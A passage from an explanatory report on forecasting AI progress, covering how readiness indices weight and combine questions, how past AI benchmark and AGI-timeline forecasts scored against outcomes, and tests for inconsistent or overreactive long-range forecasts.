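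The top scores are low in absolute terms. Even if the values of the five best questions could be added together, their answers would remove less than 15% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The highest-scoring question is also of limited use as a warning, since it resolves Yes only after AI has killed a large number of people.

Value of information can't determine whether a question should raise or lower an index, because a question scores highly if its answer would move the forecast a lot in either direction. The experts in the study thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI systems had stripped many people of rights or services. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that such a shock might lower the risk by persuading governments to act. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that in another of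 its studies, a similar group of worried experts said they would lower their estimates after warning events that killed many people or did great damage. Anyone including AI disasters in an index would have to choose a sign for them, and reversing that sign moved the invented index by 24 points.

Different groups also value different questions. The experts learned most from questions about whether developers had made AI systems safe, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. Weights based on one group's answers would therefore reflect that group's view of the problem.

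Metaculus decided not to require this method of its index makers, because the interviews and the writing of 75 questions took a lot of work and the method needs a precisely defined large question, which "Will we be ready for AGI?" isn't. Hickman says an index's weights may be less rigorous, or even "vibes-based". Such weights are a reasonable way to start a discussion, but a poor basis for treating an index value of −22 as meaningfully worse than −10.

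### Breaking a subject into parts

Issue decomposition, a method from the company Cultivate Labs, addresses a different weakness, the risk of leaving something out. The RAND Forecasting Initiative uses it. Analysts divide a broad question into drivers, the main forces that will decide the answer. They then divide each driver into sub-drivers and write forecasting questions, called signals, for each sub-driver.

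For AGI readiness, one driver might be government oversight, with outside inspection of AI models as a sub-driver. "Will Congress require independent audits before 2030?" could be a signal. Other drivers might be technical progress on safety and the ability of hospitals and power companies to withstand cyberattacks. Once the analysts have drawn the structure, they can see whether a driver has no signals, or whether six of their eight questions are about legislation.

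To build an index, they can multiply the weights down each branch. Suppose oversight gets 50% of the total, inspection gets 40% of oversight, and the audit question gets 50% of inspection. The audit question's weight is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. People may find it easier to weigh oversight against technical safety than to compare dozens of unrelated questions.

But the structure depends on who draws it. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree about the future often divide the same question in different ways. Someone who thinks the main danger is a race between countries may find no place for it in a diagram built around company safety policies, and changing the weights won't add it. A sensible compromise would be to use decomposition to cover the subject, then value of information to choose the best few questions within each part.

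### Questions that rise and fall together

If one bill in Congress would require audits, incident reports and better security at AI companies, three questions about those policies would be close to one question asked three times. The workshop participants knew this and tried to choose independent questions, but events that depend on the same few governments and companies can't be fully independent.

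Correlation between the questions doesn't change today's value of the index, but it does change how far the final value may be from it. Imagine an index of n equally weighted questions, each with a 50% chance of going well, where ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes. Its value today is zero, and the standard deviation of its final value is

100 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With eight independent questions, the standard deviation of the index's final value is about 35 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between questions, it is 75, which is more than it would be with only two independent questions, so the index is likely to finish far from zero. Showing only the expected value of zero makes the future look much more predictable than it is.

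McCaslin and colleagues tried to measure such links directly. They took questions in groups of four and asked superforecasters how likely particular combinations of answers were, and how likely extinction would be in each case. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, but 21 have more than two million. Nobody could ask about every combination for a large index, so its makers would have to ask only about the pairs of questions they suspect are linked.

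### What happens when a question ends

An index about 2030 may include questions that resolve in 2027. Suppose that, in the invented example with an index of −22, governments set up the public incident list and that question resolves Yes. If the index maker keeps the question, its probability becomes 100% and the index rises to +2. If the index maker removes it because it no longer needs forecasting, the index depends only on the other two questions and falls 18 points to −40, even though the news was good.

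Keeping resolved questions avoids that absurdity and fits Hickman's description of an index as a forecast of its own final value. But the index gradually becomes a record of past events. By late 2029, it could be at +40 mostly because of laws passed years earlier, and a new danger might hardly move it. Replacing old questions with new ones keeps the index responsive, but then its values from 2026 and 2029 measure different things.

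The Democracy Threat Index handles this better by repeating the same kinds of question for each two-year period. This works for elections, which recur, but less well for AI. A question about outside audits might be important in 2026 and irrelevant by 2030 if the dangerous work has moved from a few companies to software anyone can run.

### Averaging dates for different kinds of AGI

Some dashboards show AGI forecasts from several platforms together. An index that averages those dates with equal weights may combine forecasts of different events. Even on one platform, the dates can be years apart. In July 2026, Metaculus had a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for its stricter question, which includes assembling a model car.

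The midpoint of those dates is September 2030, but no question on the platform defines an event that forecasters expect then. Averaging the dates would make sense only if they referred to the same event.

An average can also hide changes in the forecasts it combines. In June, the two Metaculus medians were June 2028 and February 2033. By July, the median for the easier milestone had moved two months later and the median for the harder one four months earlier. The gap between them had narrowed by six months, but their midpoint had moved by only one.

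Adding a third source can move an average more than any news does. Averaging Metaculus's two July medians with the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gives about 2037, more than six years later than the average of the Metaculus medians alone. The experts' median is also conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the combined average doesn't show.

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* avoids most of these problems by not averaging. It places median forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold on a single line, each with its own statement about the future. AI Digest warns readers not to treat the months or years as definitive. The timeline shows that forecasters expect different abilities at different times, but it doesn't give a single date for AGI.

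Another solution is to run a new survey with its own index. *Frontier Watch*, a forum post, introduces a "Singularity Index" of AGI timelines. The index's creator argues that the leading AI companies' incentives distort the dates they give. Asking everyone about the same definition would at least make their answers comparable. However, the first full round of the survey isn't complete, so the index's current value is preliminary.

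### Has anyone checked an index against the world?

The forecasts inside an index are easy to check once the questions resolve, but it is much harder to check whether the index as a whole measures what it is named for. If the Readiness Index ends at +60 in 2030, that will show that most of the weighted outcomes were good, but not that the world was ready. In June 2026, Metaculus's forecasters gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030, but such a law could still leave the models easy to steal.

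A real test would need a separate measure of preparedness, chosen in advance and kept out of the index. Nobody seems to have run such a test on an AI index. The Democracy Threat Index comes closer to having one. Bright Line Watch, the group of political scientists that chose its questions, has asked experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100 since 2017. *A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, by Bright Line Watch, reports that their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025. Metaculus also has a question about the experts' future rating, which Bright Line Watch lists separately from the index. Over several years, researchers could see whether changes in the index come before changes in the ratings, although the ratings are opinions too.

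Metaculus has also calculated what the democracy index would have been in 2021 to 2024, but this is weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* notes that the organisers chose the questions in 2025. They may have avoided threats that had already come true, or concentrated on ones that were new that year, and either would make earlier years look safer. An AI index would have the same bias if its makers chose questions about this year's worries and applied them to 2022.

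The blog rates the index's live forecasts more highly. The expected threat level for 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025, then fell to 39%, and the post suggests some court and election results that might explain the fall. A movement like this can alert readers to something they had missed. But almost any movement can be plausibly explained afterwards, so a stronger test would be to write down beforehand which events should move the index, and by how much.

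## How accurate the forecasts have been

Enough questions about AI have now resolved to check some of the forecasts that an index depends on. Whether a forecast counts as accurate depends on the baseline, the simple rule it has to beat. The easiest baselines to beat use no knowledge and either give every event a 50% chance or spread the probability evenly over every possible value. The harder ones are the no-change rule, which repeats today's figure, and trend extrapolation, which assumes the recent rate of change will continue.

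### Early tests

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports a 2016 survey of AI experts, acknowledges a good reason to distrust their forecasts, because a long study of political forecasting had found that experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It argues that AI may be easier to predict than politics, since progress in fields like computer hardware and solar energy has been very regular even though nobody can foresee individual breakthroughs. The respondents also expected many milestones within ten years, so their reliability would eventually become clear.

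Researchers in the 2022 round of the same survey underestimated how soon AI would manage some tasks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that those who answered that summer, a few months before ChatGPT came out, thought AI would need years to write a high school history essay or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert.

Professional forecasters made similar mistakes. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict AI scores on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects). Scores rose much faster than the forecasters expected, and the forecasters underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did.

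Broader sets of questions gave more encouraging results. From December 2018 to December 2019, Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that compiles statistics on AI, ran a tournament with 100 questions and 2,700 predictions. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the crowd's average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.146, well below the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%. But many of the questions were still open, and those that close first tend to be easier because less can change before they close.

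A larger analysis by Metaculus staff in 2023 covered 64 yes-or-no questions on AI and 88 questions about dates and quantities. For the second kind it used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a forecast of a number as a long list of yes-or-no forecasts (will it be below 10? below 11? below 12?) and averages their Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and H(x) is 0 if x is below the actual outcome and 1 otherwise. Metaculus first rescaled each question's range to 0 to 1. A lower score is better, as with the Brier score.

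| Questions | Community Prediction | Baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 yes-or-no questions | 0.207 | 0.25 (always 50%) | 17% |
| 88 dates and quantities | 0.096 | 0.172 (even spread) | 44% |

Metaculus published the analysis in reply to a claim that its AI forecasts were close to chance, which was based on a smaller set of questions where the score was 0.237. The staff simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd with the same probabilities, and it scored worse than the actual score of 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is therefore consistent with good calibration, although 64 questions are too few to prove it.

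The baselines are the weak part of the analysis. A person who knew only last year's benchmark score would easily beat an even spread, so a 44% improvement doesn't show that Metaculus's users could beat a trend line. Metaculus doesn't seem to have repeated the analysis for the many AI questions that have resolved since.

### Three years ahead

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) compared people's forecasts with baselines that were harder to beat. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

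| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further out on every question.

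The Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise of the four, but it depended the most on luck. Experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. If the organisers had replaced one of the five with a second very hard problem, both companies would probably have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked sensible for at least another year.

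Forecasters who had seen more recent models did better. In March 2025, the median answer to the Metaculus question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* was November 2025. But only 15 people had made a forecast, and the gold-medal results that July wouldn't have met the condition that the model be publicly available.

The experts' greater accuracy on AI might come from optimism about technology in general. Participants in the XPT also forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts' median was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The experts therefore expected more progress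 than the superforecasters on climate technology as well as AI, but on climate technology this made their forecasts less accurate.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

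Individual superforecasters and experts didn't beat the no-change rule or trend extrapolation. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that rarely change. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for the AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly.

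The institute had also hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but it found almost no correlation between accuracy and those views. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried about the risks to humanity by 2100 than the least accurate quarter.

### One year ahead

The AI Digest survey for 2025 covered a shorter period and a very different group of forecasters. Most of its 421 respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of that group had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. They answered around the turn of the year, just after o3 had raised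 several of the scores, so where there are two starting scores, the table uses the later one.

| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
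| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The two forecasts that came close are less impressive than they first appear. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Pooling the two groups gave a forecast within a point of the actual result, partly because their errors cancelled out. On RE-Bench, where a score of 1 matches a human expert, the result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, and either might have scored higher.

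Respondents' forecasts were less accurate for Cybench than for any other benchmark. Based on the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that respondents focused too much on how hard the tasks were and too little on how fast scores were already rising. Many also expected companies not to publicize high scores, since a model that wins hacking competitions attracts unwelcome attention.

Respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified. Many reasoned that companies were working hard on this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the halfway mark. Epoch AI found this reasoning sound and was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the cause, because earlier checks had found errors in only 5% to 10% of them. OpenAI's later review found enough faults to limit an honest programmer's score to about 84%, so the respondents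 may have misjudged the test more than they misjudged AI.

Revenue was the largest underestimate, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4. From the correct starting figure, that growth would have given about $22 billion, which removes 40% of the error. The rest of the error arose because revenue multiplied by about 4.8 in a year, which almost nobody predicted.

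Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of its models' risks. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings went up. Their average Brier score was 0.258, slightly worse than if they had answered 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much, but respondents clearly did not match their strong results on benchmarks.

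About four in ten of the people who forecast a benchmark also gave an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Averaged over the seven quantities, 77% of the intervals contained the result, which is very good calibration. The share ranged from 87% for SWE-bench Verified to 58% for revenue, because everyone forecasting revenue faced the same surprise.

Respondents to the 2026 edition had until 25 January to predict benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Most of those forecasts can't be given a final score until the year ends.

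### Forecasts overtaken within weeks

LEAP's panel started in mid-2025 and many of its questions run to 2030 or beyond, so its record consists mainly of early checks. One of the first was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on the hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released while the survey was open, soon scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

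Luck may partly explain why the five-year forecast failed within a few weeks, because the set contained only 15 problems and the choice of problems could change the score by ten points or more. A reader of the institute's post worked out that the best models before GPT-5.2 had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five, which was five times the previous record but only two more than the earlier models had solved collectively. The forecast was still too low, because the question's rules keep the 33% score even if later models do worse on new problems.

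AI progress also quickly overtook or approached the panel's median forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before that survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was already above the public's median of 3 hours and close to the medians of the experts (3.4 hours) and superforecasters (3.5 hours), with more than seven months to go. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't separate responses given before the update from those given after it.

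Traders on Manifold did better over a similar period. In April 2026, Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* gave an 86% chance that an AI model would score at least 80% on FrontierMath's first three tiers that year. Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by June, so the April forecast has a Brier score of 0.02. The June price of 99% would score 0.0001, but by then traders could read the result in the news. A fair comparison between a market and a survey uses the market price from the day people answered the survey, because a later price benefits from information the respondents didn't have.

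Manifold's traders were even more confident on another question, giving a 96% chance in June that METR's time horizon would pass 20 hours in 2026. They could still lose, even if they are right about what AI can do, because METR considers its own measurements unreliable above 16 hours and may not publish a figure that high.

Even a complete record of the most popular AI contracts on the real-money exchanges would be short. The monthly "best AI model" contests from August 2025 to October 2026 give 15 outcomes. Suppose the favourite was priced at 80 cents one month before each deadline. If traders were perfectly calibrated, they would expect 12 favourites to win, but anything from 9 to 15 wins would be unsurprising. That range is too wide to distinguish good calibration from serious overconfidence. These contests are also about rankings, so they wouldn't test whether traders can predict the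 speed of progress.

### People and trend lines

A straight-line projection did very well at predicting when AI would forecast as well as people do. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared GPT-4.5's Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench with the superforecasters' 0.081. AI systems were improving by about 0.016 a year, so they would close the 0.020 gap in a little over a year. The institute projected that they would do so in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 several systems had probably matched the superforecasters.

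LEAP's respondents had expected AI to take longer. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. These forecasts could still prove correct, because they were about when AI would beat the superforecasters, not just match them.

The result of extrapolating a trend depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. The record for METR's 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in late April 2026. If it doubled every seven months, the long-run rate for METR's 50% horizon since 2019, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of December, which matches the median expert's forecast and almost matches the median superforecaster's. If it doubled every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, it would reach 6.4 hours. The panel's forecast looks like a good extrapolation of the older trend, though the panel may have reached its numbers some other way.

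*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecaster facing the same choice in January 2026. The best 50% time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster predicted 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below about 15. By early March the forecast seemed "clearly too conservative", according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from five hours to 40 over the year.

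METR's published figures do not yet support that impression. Its latest record is "at least 16 hours", which is below the January forecast of 24 hours that had seemed too low. If METR can't measure longer horizons by the end of December, that forecast could officially turn out too high.

Trends also break, as when o3 scored much higher on FrontierMath than any extrapolation from earlier scores would have predicted. Some forecasters then extrapolated from the jump itself. An Epoch AI researcher thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast, and later blamed his error partly on reading too much into o3.

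### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that his own predictions from March 2025 were also too slow. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who expected too much, and he says only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end of that range is three times as long as promised, which is a large error for anyone planning around those dates.

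Forecasters are not always too cautious. In the AI Digest survey, SWE-bench Verified rose by about half as much as the median respondent expected, and public concern hardly rose. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted even faster progress, with AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months. In July they revised the figure to roughly 75%, or 16 months for each predicted year.

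The result depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo average the predictions. They prefer to average over categories of prediction, which gave 58% to 66% in February. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. All of these figures are below 100%, so the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was more accurate than many of the cautious forecasts.

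Early checks also make underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because a record score can only rise. If a panel forecasts 14% for the end of 2026 and a model scores 33% in January, the forecast is already too low. If the panel had forecast 60%, we couldn't know it was too high until the end of the year. Questions about when something will happen have the same bias, because the first ones to resolve are about the events that came soonest. This accounts for part of LEAP's apparent pessimism and the XPT's result on the Olympiad. The contests on MATH and MMLU had fixed end dates, so their underestimates are better evidence.

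A benchmark's maximum score limits how far a forecast can be too low. When the score is already 72%, a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low but up to 16 points too high. Revenue has no ceiling, and the respondents who overshot on SWE-bench Verified undershot on revenue by almost half. It is therefore risky to use forecasts on saturated benchmarks to judge whether people expect too much of AI.

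How far ahead people were forecasting explains some of the differences in accuracy. Forecasts made in 2022 for the following three years were far too low, while the AI Digest medians, made about a year ahead, were mostly close on benchmarks. But LEAP's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro also covered about a year, and it proved wrong almost immediately. AI Digest and LEAP differed more in whom they surveyed than in how far ahead they forecast. AI Digest's respondents came from a community that expects rapid progress, while LEAP's organisers tried to avoid having too many people from that community.

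Respondents to the AI Digest survey who expected AGI soon were no more accurate than the others. Those who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 had an average score of −0.014 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it later had 0.059, where higher is better, but a difference that small could easily be chance. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that good scores are a long way from a machine that can do every job.

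Forecasts of AI's effects have been less reliable than forecasts of its abilities, and they have erred in both directions. Revenue was far higher than forecast, and public concern was far lower. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) sees a similar division in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario correctly described chatbots developing into agents that write notes to themselves and carry out tasks, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. Its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly failed. Forecasters can extend the steady trends in benchmarks and computing power, but elections and public moods don't have such trends. Nardo argues that politics and economics will increasingly decide how AI turns out. If so, a good record of forecasting benchmarks will become a weaker guide to future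 accuracy.

### Why a few questions can't settle who forecasts best

The XPT's four AI outcomes seem to show that domain experts are much better than superforecasters at forecasting AI. Multiplying each group's four probabilities, as if the outcomes were independent, gives the full set a chance of about 0.2% from the experts' forecasts and about 0.003% from the superforecasters'. On that calculation, the results favour the experts by 65 to 1.

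But the outcomes weren't independent. Larger models, better training and a surge of investment contributed to all four, so a forecaster who missed that in 2022 would have been wrong every time. If the four questions together provide only as much information as one typical question among them, the ratio falls to the fourth root of 65, or about 3 to 1. That is weak evidence that the experts understood AI better, and in Steinhardt's contests AI experts were further from the truth than the professional forecasters.

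A poor forecaster can also win a whole tournament if the questions are related enough that their answers are correlated. Suppose AI progress is fast in half of all years and slow in the other half, with no way to tell in advance which is coming. All ten questions in a tournament resolve Yes in a fast year and No in a slow one. Clara says 80% every time, while David knows the true odds and says 50%. In a fast year, Clara wins because her forecasts are closer to the outcome on every question.

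| | Fast year | Slow year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara's Brier score | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| David's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

David is the better forecaster, but in a year of fast AI progress Clara beats him on all ten questions. Anyone who treated the ten results as independent would have no doubt about her skill.

A forecaster's rank can depend on when they answered. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey, which looks good but not exceptional. According to the AI Futures Project, he came 8th among the 138 people who, like him, answered before o3's results came out. Most of the people ranked above him in the full table had already seen a result that he had to predict.

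Asking more questions about the same year wouldn't help much in telling whether David is the better forecaster. Clara beats him by 0.21 points in a fast year and trails him by 0.39 in a slow one, so her yearly result varies widely around an average deficit of 0.09. It would take about 44 years for that average to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, even if each year's tournament had a thousand questions.

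## Checking long-range forecasts before the date arrives

Nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades, and a good short-range record is a poor substitute, since the XPT found no link between people's accuracy over three years and their views on the risks by 2100. But some long-range forecasts contradict one another or change in ways that a careful forecaster's wouldn't, and anyone can check for those faults today. Researchers have also designed ways to reward forecasters before the outcome is known.

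### Forecasts that contradict one another

Anything that happens before 2027 also happens before 2030, so an event can't be less likely by the later date. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that in early 2026, Polymarket's traders gave AGI a 9% chance by 2027, and Kalshi's gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving it by 2030. These prices are consistent with that rule. If the earlier contract had cost 45 cents instead, and both contracts used the same definition, a trader could have bought No on the earlier one for 55 cents and Yes on the later one for 40 cents. She would have paid 95 cents in total and collected at least $1 whatever happened.

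Answers to related questions should also be consistent with each other. Metaculus users give a 0.5% chance that people will upload human minds to computers before AGI arrives, and a 4.5% chance that they will do so by five years after AGI. These forecasts are consistent because the second period includes the first. AI Impacts' researchers are less consistent. They forecast that AI will be able to do all tasks by 2042 but all occupations only by 2098, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

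Some forecasts appear to contradict each other only because medians can't always be added. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus's median date for "weakly general AI" was 3 September 2027, and its median for the wait from then until superintelligence was 28.1 months. Adding the two gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI, which looks inconsistent because a superintelligence could presumably pass any test for general AI. But the sum is the median date for superintelligence only if a later arrival of weakly general AI always goes with a longer wait. If the arrival date and the wait are unrelated, the median for superintelligence is roughly late 2031, after the median for general AI, because the wait could be very long (forecasters put a quarter of the probability on more than 117 months).

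More seriously, the October forecast gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, even though those dates had passed and the question was still open. Some users may think an existing model qualifies but hasn't been confirmed yet. Others probably haven't updated their old forecasts. A Metaculus question about a Manhattan Project for AGI has the same problem, with a quarter of its probability on dates before 10 July. If old forecasts are the cause, removing the probability on past dates and rescaling the rest would move the median for weakly general AI about a year later, to the second half of 2028.

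Comparing platforms is useful only if they define the event the same way, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's rules. In April 2026 its expected date was spring 2036. Metaculus's median in March was September 2032, according to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki. Manifold's figure is a mean, and a small chance of a very late date raises a mean much more than a median. If the event has the same chance of happening every month, the median wait is ln 2, or 69%, of the mean wait. Manifold's mean wait of about ten years would then correspond to a median of about seven, or spring 2033. That nearly matches Metaculus's date, but Manifold's traders can read Metaculus, so the agreement adds little independent support for either forecast.

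### Why LEAP's date is so much later

In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and its superforecasters gave 2047. In June, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was February 2033. The difference could come from the condition attached to LEAP's date, the definitions, or the forecasters.

LEAP's 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Without that condition, the experts' chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until about 2057, about 24 years after Metaculus's date. LEAP's experts gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, while Metaculus's users gave their version about 70%.

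The LEAP and Metaculus definitions are each stricter in some respects. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP question requires a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Most of the panel must also agree that the system exists. Metaculus accepts a demonstration at any price, but its system has to assemble a model car, while LEAP's doesn't need to control a robot. LEAP's test is probably harder overall, because an AI could pass Metaculus's exams and build the car while still being a worse lawyer than most good lawyers. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a different test, which requires "the top human performance" on most non-physical work.

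Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Unlike LEAP's panellists, Metaculus's users choose which questions to answer, and people who expect AGI soon may be keener to forecast its date.

Nobody has measured how much of the 24-year gap comes from the different definitions and how much from the different forecasters. Forecasts under Metaculus's two definitions were nearly five years apart in June, so wording could plausibly account for five years of the gap, and the AI Impacts surveys show that its effect can be far larger. The institute could measure this by giving half its panel Metaculus's wording.

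### How much a forecast should move

A rational forecast can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict the direction of the change. If a forecaster expects to give an event a 60% probability next month, she should give it 60% now.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that works without knowing what the right forecast was. They add up the squared changes in a probability:

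movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, suppose her forecast goes from p to q. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

If she can't predict the direction of her next change, q is equal to p on average, so the right-hand side averages zero.

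The chance that two coin tosses both come up heads starts at 25%, with an uncertainty of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty.

Someone who keeps changing her mind without becoming surer is therefore probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she already knew. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Excluding very brief fluctuations, prices for sports events on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved about the right amount.

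Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in experiments and in markets. Near-weekly benchmark records could therefore move AI forecasts too much, while forecasters might take months to adjust to a real change in the pace of progress.

A single forecast rarely moves enough to prove that something is wrong with it. For a probability that starts at 50% and eventually resolves, total movement (the sum of the squared changes) above 2.69 would be suspicious at the usual 5% level. A forecast that alternated between 40% and 60% would have to change 68 times to pass that threshold.

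Forecasts of dates are harder to test than forecasts of probabilities. A one-year revision is large if forecasters are sure of the date to within a few months, but trivial if they think anything from 2027 to 2100 is plausible. Augenblick and Rabin show that expected values alone can't reveal whether a series of forecasts is irrational, however much they swing. The test also needs the variance of each forecast, which most reports of AGI dates leave out.

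### The moving date for weakly general AI

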